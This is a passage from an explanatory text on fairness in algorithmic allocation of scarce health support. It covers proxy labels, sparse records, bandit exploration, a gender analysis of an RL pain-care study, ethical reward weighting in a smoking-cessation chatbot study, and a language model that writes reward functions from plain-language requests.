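Predicting costs more accurately does not solve the problem, and can make it worse. *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* describes a model that predicts costs for people in Medicare, the US public insurance for older and disabled people, far more accurately than the existing method. The model places 15.8% of Black and 22.9% of Hispanic beneficiaries in the tenth of people with the lowest predicted costs, compared with 10.1% and 12.2% under the existing method. This matches what Medicare actually spent on them. The model is meant for setting payments, where the aim is to match actual costs. If a care programme used it to choose patients, its greater accuracy would give many Black and Hispanic patients lower priority.

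Standard quality checks would not catch this either. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional evaluation would have accepted cost as reliable and well measured. Catching the problem requires comparing the label with health separately for each group, which may not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a tool called AEquity could use the records of 1,024 patients to identify the least biased of the three labels from the 2019 study.

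Researchers disagree more about what to do once they find a gap. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, accept that cost is a poor proxy for need and that a better label can fix the problem, but they oppose forcing selection rates to be equal across groups. Their example is lung cancer screening, which they assume is worthwhile for people with a risk above 2%. In one study population, 62% of White, 36% of Hispanic and 74% of Black people were above that threshold. Screening 62% of every group would include Hispanic people with a risk of 1.2%, for whom the harms probably outweigh the benefits, and exclude Black people with a risk of 2.5%, who would probably benefit. The argument is weaker for a programme with few places, because some people who would benefit will miss out wherever the threshold is set. But it is still a good reason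 to correct the measure of need before adjusting any group's share of places.

### Recorded illness, engagement and effort as proxies

Measuring need by chronic conditions is better than measuring it by spending, but a condition counts only once somebody has diagnosed and recorded it. In *The Label Is Not the Disease*, Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) measured how often conditions go unrecorded, using data from UK Biobank, a large British study that tested participants' blood at enrolment whether or not a doctor saw a need for it. Among 186,449 participants, 19% of those with blood sugar in the diabetic range had no record of diabetes or treatment for it. The figure was 32% for reduced kidney function and 62% for anaemia.

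Jeong and colleagues then trained models either on recorded diagnoses or on the blood results, and used each to pick the tenth of people without a diagnosis who most needed a test. The models trained on records found 23% to 29% fewer cases than those trained on blood results. For diabetes, the difference came entirely from non-white participants. The model trained on records found 32% of their unrecorded cases, and the one trained on blood results found 89%. But the model trained on blood results found more cases by choosing 74% of non-white participants for testing, compared with 26% for the model trained on records, and only about 3% of those it chose had blood sugar in the diabetic range. Whether that is a good use of tests depends on how scarce and burdensome they are.

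The error can disadvantage unexpected groups. Doctors recorded anaemia more often in the most deprived participants and in non-white participants, and the severity of the anaemia did not explain the difference. A programme therefore has to check which groups' needs its records understate.

Programmes that work through phones and apps use other proxies, such as listening time, brushing time or people's ratings of their own effort. All of these can be wrong for reasons that differ between groups. If a woman listens on her sister's phone, her own log won't show it, but a message left playing while she is in another room is logged as listening. Two people who try equally hard may rate their effort as 5 and 8 out of 10. Listening is also only a step towards healthier behaviour, so whether it leads to that behaviour needs to be tested separately. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management*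 notes that vulnerable groups make fewer medical visits even when their health risks are equal or greater, so visits are a flawed proxy too.

A simple model helps to work out when such errors change who gets support. Suppose that for people in group g

proxy = a + b × true outcome

where a is a fixed error for that group and b is the share of any real change that the proxy picks up. A programme that targets by need compares levels, so a difference between groups in either a or b can distort its ranking. The cost score had this problem, since it started Black patients $1,801 lower at the same level of illness. A programme that targets by benefit compares the proxy with and without support, so a cancels out and

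measured gain = b × true gain

If b is the same for everyone, the ranking is right even though every measured gain is wrong. But support can go to the wrong group if b differs between people.

In the three-group example, suppose the chances in the table come from phone logs that record all of A's engaged weeks but only 45% of B's, because many of B's patients listen on other people's phones. B's recorded chances of 0.2 and 0.4 would mean real chances of 0.44 and 0.89. A call would raise the real chance by 0.44 in B and 0.4 in A, so B should get all ten calls, but the policy would still give them to A. The policy makes this mistake whenever the logs record less than half of B's engaged weeks.

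Support can also change the proxy without changing the outcome. After a call from a coach, people may report more effort because they want to please the coach. Suppose a call led patients in C to let messages play without listening, and their recorded engagement rose from 0.8 to 1. C would then tie with B for calls, even though the calls would not help C.

### Why some groups get worse estimates

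Even with a perfect reward, the programme still has to estimate what a call does from its records, and some groups have far fewer of these than others. The uncertainty in an estimated gain is roughly

standard error = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀)

where p₁ and p₀ are the chances of being engaged with and without a call, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of records of each kind. Suppose a call would actually raise B's chance from 0.2 to 0.7, so that B should come before A, whose gain of 0.4 the programme already knows. With 400 records of each kind for B, the standard error is 0.03, and the programme will almost certainly rank B first. With 25 of each, it is 0.12, and there is about a one in five chance that B's estimated gain falls below 0.4 and B gets nothing. The true risk is higher if the records come from the same few people week after week, because repeated observations of one person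 add less information than observations of different people.

Pooling similar people, as Mate and colleagues did, reduces noise but replaces each person's own gain with their cluster's average. If a cluster contains 400 records from patients like A and 25 from patients like B as first described, the estimated gain for everyone in it is (400 × 0.4 + 25 × 0.2) ÷ 425 = 0.39. This is close to the true value for A but almost twice the true value for B.

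B's patients would benefit from this mistake, but others lose from pooling. Suppose two of B's ten patients would gain 0.7 from a call and the other eight only 0.075. The average gain is still 0.2, so the policy calls none of the ten, although two of them would gain more than anyone in A. Splitting the cluster would help only if something in the enrolment data distinguished those two, and even then the programme would have to estimate their gain from two people.

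SCORE2, a European calculator of cardiovascular risk, pools people on a much larger scale. Its developers divided Europe into four regions and adjusted the calculator to the average risk in each. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* cites Dutch analyses in which SCORE2 performed worse for people of low socioeconomic status and people of non-Dutch origin.

Missing records cause a different kind of error. A blank under "family history of disease" can mean that no relative had the disease or that nobody wrote it down. A model that treats both cases the same underestimates risk for groups whose histories often go unrecorded. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* found that reporting of family history differed between Black and White participants, and that a model that ignored race underestimated Black participants' risk. When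 the model took race into account, the share of Black participants in the higher-risk half rose from 66.1% to 74.4%.

People who seldom see a doctor leave fewer records of every kind. Among UK Biobank participants with blood sugar in the diabetic range, 99% of those tested for it in the previous year already had a record of diabetes, compared with 39% of those without a recent test.

Less accurate estimates can still lead to decisions that are nearly as good. Coots and colleagues compared two models of diabetes risk, only one of which used race. The model without race was clearly less accurate, yet 94% of people got the same screening recommendation from both. Most of the others were close to the threshold, where screening makes little difference, so using race improved the total benefit by only about 0.2% on a simplified measure. This is less reassuring when support is scarce and the programme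 chooses whom to call each week, because an error that barely affects the total benefit can then leave someone without calls all year.

### People who never get help, and people who leave

Random errors in the estimates do not favour any group at first, but a programme that chooses people by those estimates tends to correct its overestimates of a group's gain and not its underestimates. Suppose again that a call would add 0.5 for B, but the 25 calls on record went unusually badly and the estimate is 0.35. The programme calls only A. Over the next year it gains 520 records of calls to A and none of calls to B. It also gains 520 records of B's patients without calls, which improve the estimate of how they do alone but not of how they respond to a call. If the first 25 calls had gone unusually well, B would have received more calls, and the results would soon have corrected the estimate.

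A cost label can create a similar feedback loop. Patients who get less care have lower costs, which lowers their predicted cost and makes them less likely to get extra care the next year.

The remedy is *exploration*, which means sometimes giving support to people who do not rank first in order to learn how they respond. LinUCB, a widely used contextual bandit algorithm, does this by adding a bonus for uncertainty:

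score = estimated reward + α × uncertainty of the estimate

The constant α sets how much the algorithm explores. An option with few records gets a large bonus, which shrinks as records accumulate. Thompson sampling, another common method, draws a random value for each option from the range the data make plausible, then chooses the option with the highest value. Guaranteeing everyone a minimum chance of support also produces evidence about options with few records.

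In the original three-group example, using one of the ten weekly calls to learn how group B responds means 0.2 fewer engaged patients per week. Over a year, these calls would add 52 records to the initial 25 and reduce the standard error of B's estimated response to a call from about 0.10 to 0.06. That loss seems reasonable in a long-running programme, but harder to justify in one that will end after ten weeks.

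Dropout also distorts the data. Suppose six of B's ten patients never listen and eventually leave, and the programme deletes their records. All of B's engagement came from the four who stay, so B's recorded chance of being engaged rises from 0.2 to 0.5 without anyone doing better. The gap between groups appears to shrink, and B appears to need less support. If calls work mainly by persuading people to stay, deleting the records of those who leave also hides much of the benefit.

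Counting everyone who leaves as not engaged avoids this, although some may have left because they no longer needed the programme. Another method gives extra weight to people who stayed but resemble those who left. Jeong and colleagues used a version of it for participants whose follow-up ended early. This method works only if the data capture the reasons for leaving.

Other people are missing from the data from the start. Coots and colleagues describe a score that estimates the risk of dying in hospital from heart failure and helps decide who gets intensive or specialist care. In the data behind it, Black patients had a lower death rate than expected, possibly because people who had already seen a cardiologist were more likely to get into the cardiology service, and fewer Black patients had seen one. The Black patients in the data may therefore have been those with better access to care and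 lower risk. At a hospital that serves many people without such access, the score could underestimate Black patients' risk.

### Gender and therapy time in a chronic pain programme

Patients with chronic pain often benefit from cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches ways of coping, but therapists are scarce. Piette and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 278 patients at two US Veterans Affairs healthcare systems. One group had ten weekly 45-minute phone sessions with a therapist. For the other, a reinforcement learning algorithm chose each week among a recorded message from the therapist, a 15-minute call and a 45-minute call. After six months, 37% of patients in the algorithm's group had a clinically meaningful improvement in pain-related disability, compared with 19% in the other group. The algorithm's group also used less than half as much therapist time.

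Women made up only 12.5% of the patients, so the algorithm had much less evidence about them than about men. *Investigating Gender Fairness in Machine Learning-driven Personalized Care for Chronic Pain* (Gajane, Newman, Piette and colleagues, 2024) used the trial's data to study whether such an algorithm would serve women and men equally well. It examined the eight *features*, or pieces of patient information, on which the algorithm bases its choice. These included sleep, pain, practice of coping skills and whether the patient met a walking goal.

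The reward combined the change in a patient's step count with answers to two questions about how far pain interfered with enjoyment of life and with general activity. Each part contributed up to 0.5. The algorithm subtracted 0.02 for a short call and 0.06 for a long one to account for the therapist's time.

Trial records contain the reward only for the option the patient received. The researchers therefore fitted a model that estimated the reward for any option from a patient's features, and used it to simulate 50,000 patient interactions with the same proportion of women. They ran LinUCB 100 times with each set of features.

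| Features used | Average reward, men | Average reward, women | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 0.446 | 0.457 | +0.011 |
| All except both questions on pain interference | 0.434 | 0.416 | −0.018 |
| All except interference with enjoyment | 0.439 | 0.427 | −0.012 |
| All except interference with activity | 0.442 | 0.430 | −0.012 |
| All except the walking goal | 0.439 | 0.426 | −0.013 |
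| All except sleep quality and duration | 0.455 | 0.458 | +0.003 |

*RL-Driven Pain Care Recommendations* (Gajane, 2024) reports that almost all of the 22 feature combinations the team tried produced a gender gap. With all eight features, women did slightly better than men. Removing either or both of the pain questions, or the walking goal, left women doing worse than men. Removing the two sleep features left no statistically significant gap and gave both women and men their highest average reward, so in this case fairness did not require a lower reward for either group.

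The reward partly explains this pattern. It measures pain interference and walking, so it is not surprising that removing information about them makes the choices worse. Sleep is not part of the reward, and the sleep features may have added more noise than information. If the reward had included sleep, a different set of features might have been best.

The gaps are also small, at most 0.018 on a scale of about 0 to 1, and Gajane and colleagues say that their clinical significance is unclear. The statistical tests compare simulated runs, so more runs would make even a tiny gap statistically significant without adding information about real women, who make up only about 21 of the 168 patients in the data. The results are good evidence that the choice of features can change who benefits, but they don't reliably show which features would be fair in another clinic.

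A clinic would not know the best features in advance, so the researchers designed a method called NestedRecommendation that learns them. In each interaction, it makes two choices:

1. Thompson sampling chooses a set of features.
2. LinUCB uses those features to choose the message, the short call or the long call.

The method then uses the observed reward to update both parts. In the experiments, the best feature set was the one that best combined a high average reward with a small gap between women and men, weighted equally. A clinic could choose other weights.

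The method eventually settled on the best set, which it used in 86% of all interactions. Clinicians can speed up the learning by entering how well they expect each set to work. In the simulations, all sets had actual average rewards of about 0.44. The method used the best set in 56% of the first 10,000 interactions when the initial expectation was 0.33, and in 46% when it was a less realistic 0.17.

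The trial's 168 patients, with ten weekly sessions each, would supply only 1,680 of those first 10,000 interactions. A clinic would need about six programmes of that size to reach 10,000, and many patients would meanwhile receive recommendations based on inferior features. A large health system might manage this, but a single clinic would probably do better to choose the features from existing records. More exploration would not necessarily help women. Gajane and colleagues tried ten values of α, the exploration parameter in LinUCB, and found no discernible effect on the gender gap.

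Their method also relies on the reward being accurate. Half of the reward comes from patients' ratings of how much pain interferes with their lives. If women and men with equally disabling pain rate it differently, the algorithm could achieve equal average rewards while giving one group less relief. Gajane and colleagues add that women might answer the daily questions less reliably or less often, which could greatly affect how well the algorithm serves them, but they did not study this.

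## Adding ethical principles to the reward: a smoking-cessation study

Better labels and fuller records make estimates of benefit more accurate, but a policy that maximises benefit can still pass over the same people week after week, even when its estimates are accurate. A programme can also change what the policy maximises by adding reward for helping people who are struggling, have waited a long time or want the help. Albers, Melo and colleagues (2025) explored this approach in *Psychological, economic, and ethical factors in human feedback*, using data from a programme that prepares smokers and vapers to quit.

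Participants had up to five text sessions with a chatbot called Kai, a few days apart. In each session, Kai asked about their motivation and suggested one of 37 short activities at random, such as listing reasons for quitting or learning a breathing exercise. In the next session, Kai asked them to rate their effort on it from 0 to 10. Between sessions, each participant had a 20% chance of getting a message from one of two human coaches, both master's students in psychology. The coaches could see what the participant had told Kai, and spent five to ten minutes on each message.

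Researchers call this a *micro-randomised* design because it randomises each person again at each opportunity. Everyone has the same chance of a message whatever their state, so the records don't have the gap that forms when a programme never calls some people.

The researchers recruited participants on Prolific, a website for paid studies. Of the 852 people who started the first session, 500 completed all five. The analysis covers 679 people, about half of them daily smokers and half daily vapers. They provided 2,326 samples, each linking one session to the next, and 465 of these included a coach's message.

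### What the messages changed

The team estimated three effects on people's effort and on how likely they said they would have been to return to an unpaid programme. Each range in brackets has a 95% probability of containing the true effect, according to the statistical model.

| Comparison | Effort (0 to 10) | Stated likelihood of returning (−5 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Message since the last session | +0.08 (−0.13 to 0.29) | +0.03 (−0.15 to 0.22) |
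| At least one message so far | +0.39 (0.17 to 0.62) | +0.29 (0.08 to 0.50) |
| Additional messages | +0.14 (−0.21 to 0.50) | +0.06 (−0.24 to 0.37) |

A message made little difference to the next activity, but people who had received one at some point made slightly more effort than people who had not. Albers and colleagues suggest that a human coach makes people feel accountable, and that this feeling lasts. They found only weak evidence that further messages helped, so they recommend that a coach check in with everyone at least once.

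The narrow range for the delayed effect understates its uncertainty, because the comparison does not account for the session number. The share of people who had received a message grew with every session, from 20% before the second to 59% before the fifth. If effort rose over the sessions for any other reason, part of that rise would look like an effect of the messages.

The evidence that messages keep people in the programme is weaker still. It comes from answers to the hypothetical question about an unpaid programme, and actual attendance barely differed. After the first session, 87.3% of people who got a message came back and answered questions about their state, compared with 86.1% of people who got no message.

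These results are hard to apply to an ordinary programme because the participants were paid. They may already have felt obliged to do the activities, which would reduce the effect a coach could have. On the other hand, the researchers told them that they might have to confirm reading a message to be invited back, and they confirmed reading 82% of the messages. People in an ordinary programme might ignore more messages.

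### Twelve states and a price for each message

To decide who should get a message, the researchers built a reinforcement learning model. They considered six pieces of information and kept the three that made the most difference to the estimated long-run reward:

- how important it is to the person to prepare for quitting now (low, medium or high)
- *self-efficacy*, meaning how confident the person is that they can prepare (low or high)
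- how much they would appreciate a message from a human coach (low or high)

This gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 states. The reward is the person's effort, e, converted to a scale from 0 to 1 so that the average effort of 5.74 earns exactly 0.5:

reward = e ÷ (2 × 5.74) if effort is below average

reward = 1 − (10 − e) ÷ (2 × (10 − 5.74)) if effort is above average

An effort of 3 earns 0.26 and an effort of 8 earns 0.77. The discount factor is 0.85.

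With no limit on the coaches' time, the best policy sends messages in ten of the twelve states. In the other two, a message lowers the long-run reward. In both states, preparing to quit is very important to the person, but either their confidence or their appreciation of human feedback is low. The data do not show why. One possible reason, based on earlier research, is that motivated people may experience human support as controlling or as a sign that someone doubts their ability.

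The researchers simulated 100 sessions under several policies. Average effort reached 6.32 if nobody ever got a message, 6.97 if everyone always did, and 7.08 under the best policy. Withholding messages in the two harmful states therefore adds only 0.11 points. The team used the same estimates to choose the policy and to simulate it, so the simulation is not independent evidence of even this small advantage. A hundred sessions would also take most of a year, but the participants provided data on at most four intervals between sessions.

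In practice, a coach cannot write to everyone in ten of the twelve states. To reduce the number of messages, the model subtracts a cost, c, from the reward whenever it sends one:

reward with a message = effort reward − c

As the cost rises, the policy drops the states where a message does least.

| Cost per message | States that still get messages |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.03 | 8 |
| 0.05 | 7 |
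| 0.07 | 5 |
| 0.09 | 4 |
| 0.10 | 3 |
| 0.12 | 1 |
| 0.18 | 0 |

Up to a cost of 0.07, the policy sends about half as many messages with little loss of effort. At 0.09, people who score high on all three features stop getting messages, and average effort clearly falls. At the highest costs, the people who still get messages have high confidence and low or medium importance. They believe they can prepare to quit but don't consider it urgent, and a message seems to make it more important to them.

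The cost works like the subsidy in the Whittle index, so a state's index is the highest cost at which people in that state still get messages. For people who score high on all three features, the index is between 0.07 and 0.09.

The exact order of the states is uncertain because the 465 messages, spread over twelve states, average only 39 per state. With 39 messages, an estimate of average effort has a standard error of about 0.44 points, or 0.04 to 0.05 on the reward scale, and most differences between neighboring states in the table are smaller than that. Where a state had fewer than ten samples with or without a message, the model used the average effort instead.

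### Why the standard model is not neutral

Albers and colleagues call even this standard model "value-laden". Maximising total effort already implies a view of who should get scarce help, even with no ethical principle added. Under a tight budget, the model favours people who are already doing well and who want feedback. People who make little effort on their own, and people who have waited a long time, get fewer messages than the participants would have given them.

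The reward formula also slightly favors people who are doing well. An extra point of effort adds 0.117 to the reward when a person's effort is above average, but only 0.087 when it is below. Raising one person's effort from 7 to 8 therefore counts about a third more than raising another's from 3 to 4. The researchers chose the formula so that average effort would give a reward of 0.5, and don't present it as an ethical choice. Dividing effort by 10 would have counted every point equally.

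Effort is also only a proxy for quitting, which the study did not measure. *Psychology-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situated Virtual Coaching in Smoking Cessation* (Albers, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes the study, also reports results using people's stated likelihood of returning as the reward instead. With no cost, nine states got messages instead of ten, and at least one of the nine was not among the original ten. Since two reasonable measures of engagement led to different lists, a third measure, such as whether people quit, could lead to yet another.

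### Principles for sharing scarce help

If every reward reflects some view of who should come first, a programme can at least choose that view deliberately. Albers and colleagues took their options from a 2009 paper by Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel on scarce medical resources, which groups the principles into four categories:

- **Treating people equally**, for example by lottery or by serving whoever came first.
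- **Favouring the worst-off**, by putting the sickest or the youngest first.
- **Maximising total benefit**, by helping those whose prospects improve most.
- **Promoting and rewarding social usefulness**, by giving priority to people such as health workers, who will be useful to others, or past organ donors, who already have been.

Persad and colleagues argue that no single principle covers everything that matters morally. That leaves open how to combine several principles, and countries did so differently even in their guidelines for intensive care during the COVID-19 pandemic. Many made total benefit central, but they disagreed about whether younger patients should have some priority regardless of medical considerations.

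The study had to adjust these principles in two ways to apply them to coaching. A donated organ goes to one person once, but a coach can write to the same person many times, so the study added another version of equal treatment that gives priority to whoever has had the fewest messages. It also added *autonomy*, the principle of respecting people's own wishes, because some people do not want human feedback.

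After the last session, 449 participants divided 100 points among eleven such rules. The researchers grouped the rules under five rewards:

| Principle | A message earns more reward if the person… | Participants' average weight |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest benefit | will increase their effort most because of it | 30.8% |
| Worst-off first | would make the least effort without it | 25.3% |
| Equal treatment | has waited longest since their last message | 22.2% |
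| Personal priority | has a high priority because of age or usefulness to society | 13.0% |
| Autonomy | appreciates human feedback most | 8.6% |

### Turning principles into numbers

The effort reward already represents the greatest benefit. Each of the other four principles becomes an *auxiliary reward*, an extra amount that the policy earns for sending a message to someone whom the principle favours. The principles use different units, such as days of waiting or ratings of appreciation, so the model first converts each one to a scale from 0 to 1:

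auxiliary reward = (person's value − lowest possible value) ÷ (highest possible value − lowest possible value)

It then multiplies each reward by a weight, adds them up and subtracts the cost of the message:

total = w₁ × effort + w₂ × worst-off + w₃ × waiting + w₄ × priority + w₅ × autonomy − c

A simplified version with two invented people, Nina and Tom, shows how much the weights matter. Without a message, Nina would make an effort of 8 and Tom an effort of 3, so their worst-off scores are (10 − 8) ÷ 10 = 0.2 and (10 − 3) ÷ 10 = 0.7. A message would help Nina more, so her benefit score is 0.8 and Tom's is 0.5.

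| Weights | Nina | Tom | Who gets the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit 0.8, worst-off 0.2 | 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68 | 0.40 + 0.14 = 0.54 | Nina |
| Benefit 0.5, worst-off 0.5 | 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50 | 0.25 + 0.35 = 0.60 | Tom |

The order changes when the weight on benefit falls below 0.625. The participants' weights for these two principles, rescaled to add up to 1, are 0.55 and 0.45, so Tom would get the message.

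Now suppose the programme also considers autonomy. Nina and Tom rate how they would view a message on a scale from −10 to 10. Nina answers 8 and Tom answers −4, which give autonomy scores of 0.9 and 0.3. When all three principles are combined using the participants' weights, again rescaled, Nina scores 0.58 and Tom 0.55, so the message goes to Nina after all. Autonomy has the smallest weight of the three, but it decides the outcome because the other two principles nearly cancel out.

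In the three-group example, a call adds 0.4 in group A, 0.2 in B and 0 in C. Including the worst-off principle can change which group gets all ten calls, but the other two groups still get none. The worst-off scores are 0.5 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, so the calls go to A if the weight on benefit is above about 0.71 and to B if it is lower.

A reward for waiting works differently because it grows until the person gets help. Suppose benefit has a weight of 0.8 and waiting a weight of 0.2, and the waiting score rises by 0.25 for each week without a call, up to 1 after four weeks. Each week, the ten patients with the highest scores get a call. A patient in A who had a call last week scores 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. A patient in B starts at 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and gains 0.05 for each week of waiting. After four weeks, the patients in B reach 0.36 and get the calls, and then the cycle starts again.

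Under this rule, B gets the calls every fifth week, and 18.6 patients engage on average, compared with 19 when A gets every call. C's score never rises above 0.2, so no calls go to patients who would not benefit. But B's average chance of being engaged rises only from 0.2 to 0.24, so access improves much more than outcomes. A heavier weight on waiting would soon waste calls. If benefit and waiting are each weighted 0.5, C gets all ten calls in the fourth week.

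### Simulating a programme with limited messages

Albers and colleagues then simulated an ongoing programme with 166 places. People have up to nine sessions, 15% of them drop out after each one, and newcomers fill the empty places. One coach spends six minutes on each message and can write about 58 a day, enough for 35% of participants. They compared six policies, adjusting the penalty for sending a message so that each policy reached about the same share of people.

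The standard policy, which considers only benefit, sent around 80% of its messages to the people who would benefit most. When the researchers added autonomy to the reward, this share fell to about 50%. The drop is surprisingly large, given that they used the participants' weights, which counted benefit more than three times as much as autonomy.

This is probably because the two rewards are on different scales. No state gets messages at a cost of 0.18, so a single message always adds less than 0.18 to the long-run effort reward. The autonomy reward, however, is 1 for people with high appreciation and 0 for everyone else. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.78 for benefit (the effort reward) and 0.22 for autonomy. A message therefore adds at most about 0.14 for its benefit, but 0.22 for reaching someone with high appreciation. Programme designers who choose weights without checking the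 scales may give a principle far more influence than they intended.

Putting the worst-off first conflicted with both benefit and autonomy, because people who were struggling tended to benefit less from a message and to want one less. Sending more messages to people who made little effort meant sending far fewer to those who would benefit most and those who most wanted them. Favouring either of those groups meant sending fewer to people who were struggling. A programme like this one therefore cannot fully satisfy all three principles.

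The conflict between equal treatment and benefit may be smaller than the model implies. The study's first analysis suggested that one message brings most of the gain and that later ones add little. If so, sending a message to someone who has never had one would be fairer and more effective than sending another to someone who has had several. The model cannot represent this because its estimate of benefit ignores how many messages a person has had. The time since the last message affects only the reward for waiting, not predicted effort.

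Albers and colleagues examined who gets messages under each policy, but they did not report how much total effort each policy loses. They call for a randomised trial that compares ways of allocating messages. Such a trial could also place the activities in a full quitting programme and test whether people who make more effort are more likely to quit.

### People who do not want help

Many digital programmes respect people's wishes by offering human support only on request. But many people never ask, because they prefer to manage alone, see no use in it or lack the time, and some of them would have benefited. Other programmes also guarantee everyone a minimum amount of support, which can put some people off.

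The smoking study shows that a benefit-maximising policy can conflict strongly with people's wishes. Six of the twelve states involve low appreciation of human feedback, and with no cost, the policy that maximises effort still sends messages in at least four of them. According to the model, people in these states will make more effort if a coach writes to them, even though they are less keen on it.

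However, people with low appreciation in this model did not necessarily reject support, because the researchers divided people at the median rating, which was 6 on a scale from −10 to 10. Someone who rated a message at 5 would have welcomed it, but falls in the same category as someone who rated it at −10. The volunteers may also have been unusually open to human feedback, since people who strongly dislike it had little reason to join. The study therefore provides limited evidence about people who do not want support.

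Treating autonomy as a reward is also a questionable way to respect a refusal. In a weighted sum, a high score on other principles can outweigh a person's wishes. If the programme gave autonomy no weight, or too little, Tom could get a message he had said he did not want. The philosophers Goodman and Houk argue that respecting autonomy means letting the patient have the final say on whether to go ahead with a treatment. On that view, a programme should remove everyone who has declined before ranking the rest.

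This would also reduce the conflict with helping the worst-off. The autonomy reward prioritises the people who appreciate feedback most, and in this study they tended to be doing well already. But a right to refuse a message does not give enthusiastic people a stronger claim to one. If the programme only honoured refusals, a struggling person who was lukewarm about feedback would keep their place in the ranking, and each refusal would free a message for someone else. The programme would still have to ask again occasionally, because people's views of human feedback can change between sessions.

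### Whether participants should set the weights

Participants gave less than a third of their points to the principle of greatest benefit, the only one in the standard model. When the researchers simulated a policy with the participants' weights for all five principles, fewer messages went to the people who would benefit from them most or appreciated them most. More went to people who had waited a long time, would make little effort alone or had a high personal priority. One participant wanted to help the neediest first but also "give feedback at least once to each person".

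Asking participants makes sense because they know what it is like to struggle with such a programme and the result affects them. But the way the researchers asked probably influenced the weights. Equal treatment appeared as three of the eleven rules and autonomy as only one, so someone who spread their points evenly would have given about 27 to equal treatment and 9 to autonomy. Autonomy averaged 8.6 points per rule and equal treatment 7.4, which reverses their order. Benefit and worst-off first still rank highest, with 15.4 and 12.7.

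Some participants may also have misunderstood the rules. Before seeing them, participants described in their own words how the chatbot should decide. Albers quotes someone who wrote that "the people who are struggling the most should receive the feedback" and then gave all 100 points to the largest increase in the chance of success. This person may have changed their mind, but it is at least as likely that they assumed struggling people would gain most, when in this study such people tended to gain less. Some of the support for maximising benefit may therefore reflect a wish to help those in need.

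The people who chose the weights also did not represent everyone the programme might serve. Only 449 of the 852 people who started the first session gave their preferences, and those who had left by then may have needed a coach's message most. The participants in the analysis were 36 years old on average, and more than half had a university degree. Older or less educated people might need more support, including help with the technology.

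Even if the vote were representative, the average could hide deep disagreement. A weight of 30% could mean that everyone cares moderately about a principle, or that three in ten people care only about that principle. A majority could also vote to ignore the wishes of the few who want to be left alone, but such a vote probably would not entitle the programme to write to them.

In medicine, many experts recommend that teams from several disciplines decide how to allocate scarce resources. Albers and colleagues suggest showing such a team the best policy for each of several sets of weights and letting it choose one. This seems better than asking for weights directly, because few people could predict that a weight of 0.22 on autonomy will redirect almost a third of the messages. They also recommend explaining to participants why the policy was chosen, and telling people who did not get a message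 what would have led to a different decision.

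## Rewards written from plain-language goals or expert choices

People who run health programmes find it difficult to set reward weights by hand. A health worker may know that older mothers with low incomes need more calls this month, but not what number in a reward function would get them those calls. Some researchers have a language model write the reward from a request in ordinary words. Others infer the reward from experts' decisions about whom to help. Most of these experiments use data from ARMMAN, the nonprofit behind the Indian maternal health phone programme described earlier. The standard reward in that programme is 1 for an engaged mother and 0 for anyone else.

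A reward can favour a group by counting its engaged weeks more heavily. "Give priority to older mothers with low incomes" might become

reward = engaged × (1 + 2 × older × low income)

where each word stands for 1 if it is true of the mother and 0 if not. An engaged week then counts as 3 for a mother who is both older and on a low income, and as 1 for anyone else. Tripling a person's reward also triples their Whittle index, so these mothers move up the list unless a call does nothing for them.

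If the health worker had asked for "older mothers and low-income mothers", the reward could instead add a bonus for each characteristic, and older mothers with high incomes would also get higher priority. Neither request specifies what age counts as "older" or how much priority to give.

### The Decision-Language Model

Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, built a system that turns such requests into rewards and revises them after a simulation. It works in a loop:

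1. A language model, Google's Gemini Pro, receives the request, a list of what the programme records about each mother, and instructions for writing a reward as one line of code.
2. It proposes several rewards. For each one, reinforcement learning looks for the policy that earns the most of that reward within the budget.
3. The system simulates each policy and calculates what share of all engaged weeks comes from each age band, income bracket, language group and so on.
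4. The language model reads these shares and picks the reward that best fits the request. That reward becomes an example in the next round's instructions.

In one run, the request was to "slightly focus on the oldest" while still giving some priority to everyone. One candidate reward favoured mothers over 30, and another favoured those over 40. Women aged 51 to 60 accounted for 28.2% of engaged weeks under the first and 31.7% under the second, and the language model picked the second. Because these shares measure engagement rather than calls, a group that listens well without help can look well served even if it gets no calls.

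Behari and colleagues tested 16 requests. For each, they wrote a hidden reward that expressed what they meant, and used it to score the policies. Random calls scored 0, and a policy trained directly on the hidden reward scored 1. On average, the standard reward scored 0.57, the language model's first attempts 0.85 and its revised rewards 0.92. Revision sometimes lowered the score, which fell from 1.00 to 0.92 for a request to favour both the youngest and the oldest mothers.

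These scores are less impressive because the instructions to the language model included a worked example with the same weights, 0.1 and 2, as the hidden rewards. Those weights are also a strange reading of "slightly", since an engaged week counts 21 times as much for a favoured mother (2.1) as for anyone else (0.1). One of the system's own rewards used 1.2 and 1, which seems closer to what a health worker would mean.

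Suppose the request in the three-group example is to favour group B slightly. B gets the calls only if an engaged week there counts more than twice as much as one in A. Weights of 1.2 for B and 1 for A would therefore leave all ten calls with A, while a ratio of 21 to 1 would move them all to B. Gains vary more in a real population, so calls would shift more gradually, but the health worker would still need to see the resulting list to know whether it matched the request.

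The model handled vague requests less well. In one, the researchers asked it to infer which mothers had technical difficulties in reaching a phone. They meant mothers whose husband or family owned the phone, but the model wrote rewards using other characteristics, such as illiteracy or a preference for evening calls. On average, only 6% of the characteristics it used were the intended ones. The policies still scored 0.92, perhaps because the substitutes were correlated with phone ownership, as Behari and colleagues suggest. The test may also have been lenient, since the standard reward scored 0.64 on this request without using any characteristics.

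Language models have improved greatly since this experiment, so outright misreadings are probably rarer. But even a better model can't infer from the word "slightly" how many engaged weeks the health worker would give up.

### Effects on groups nobody mentioned

The number of calls is fixed, so giving more to a favoured group leaves fewer for others. Characteristics such as age, income and education are correlated, so the losses can fall mainly on one other group, even if the request did not concern that group.

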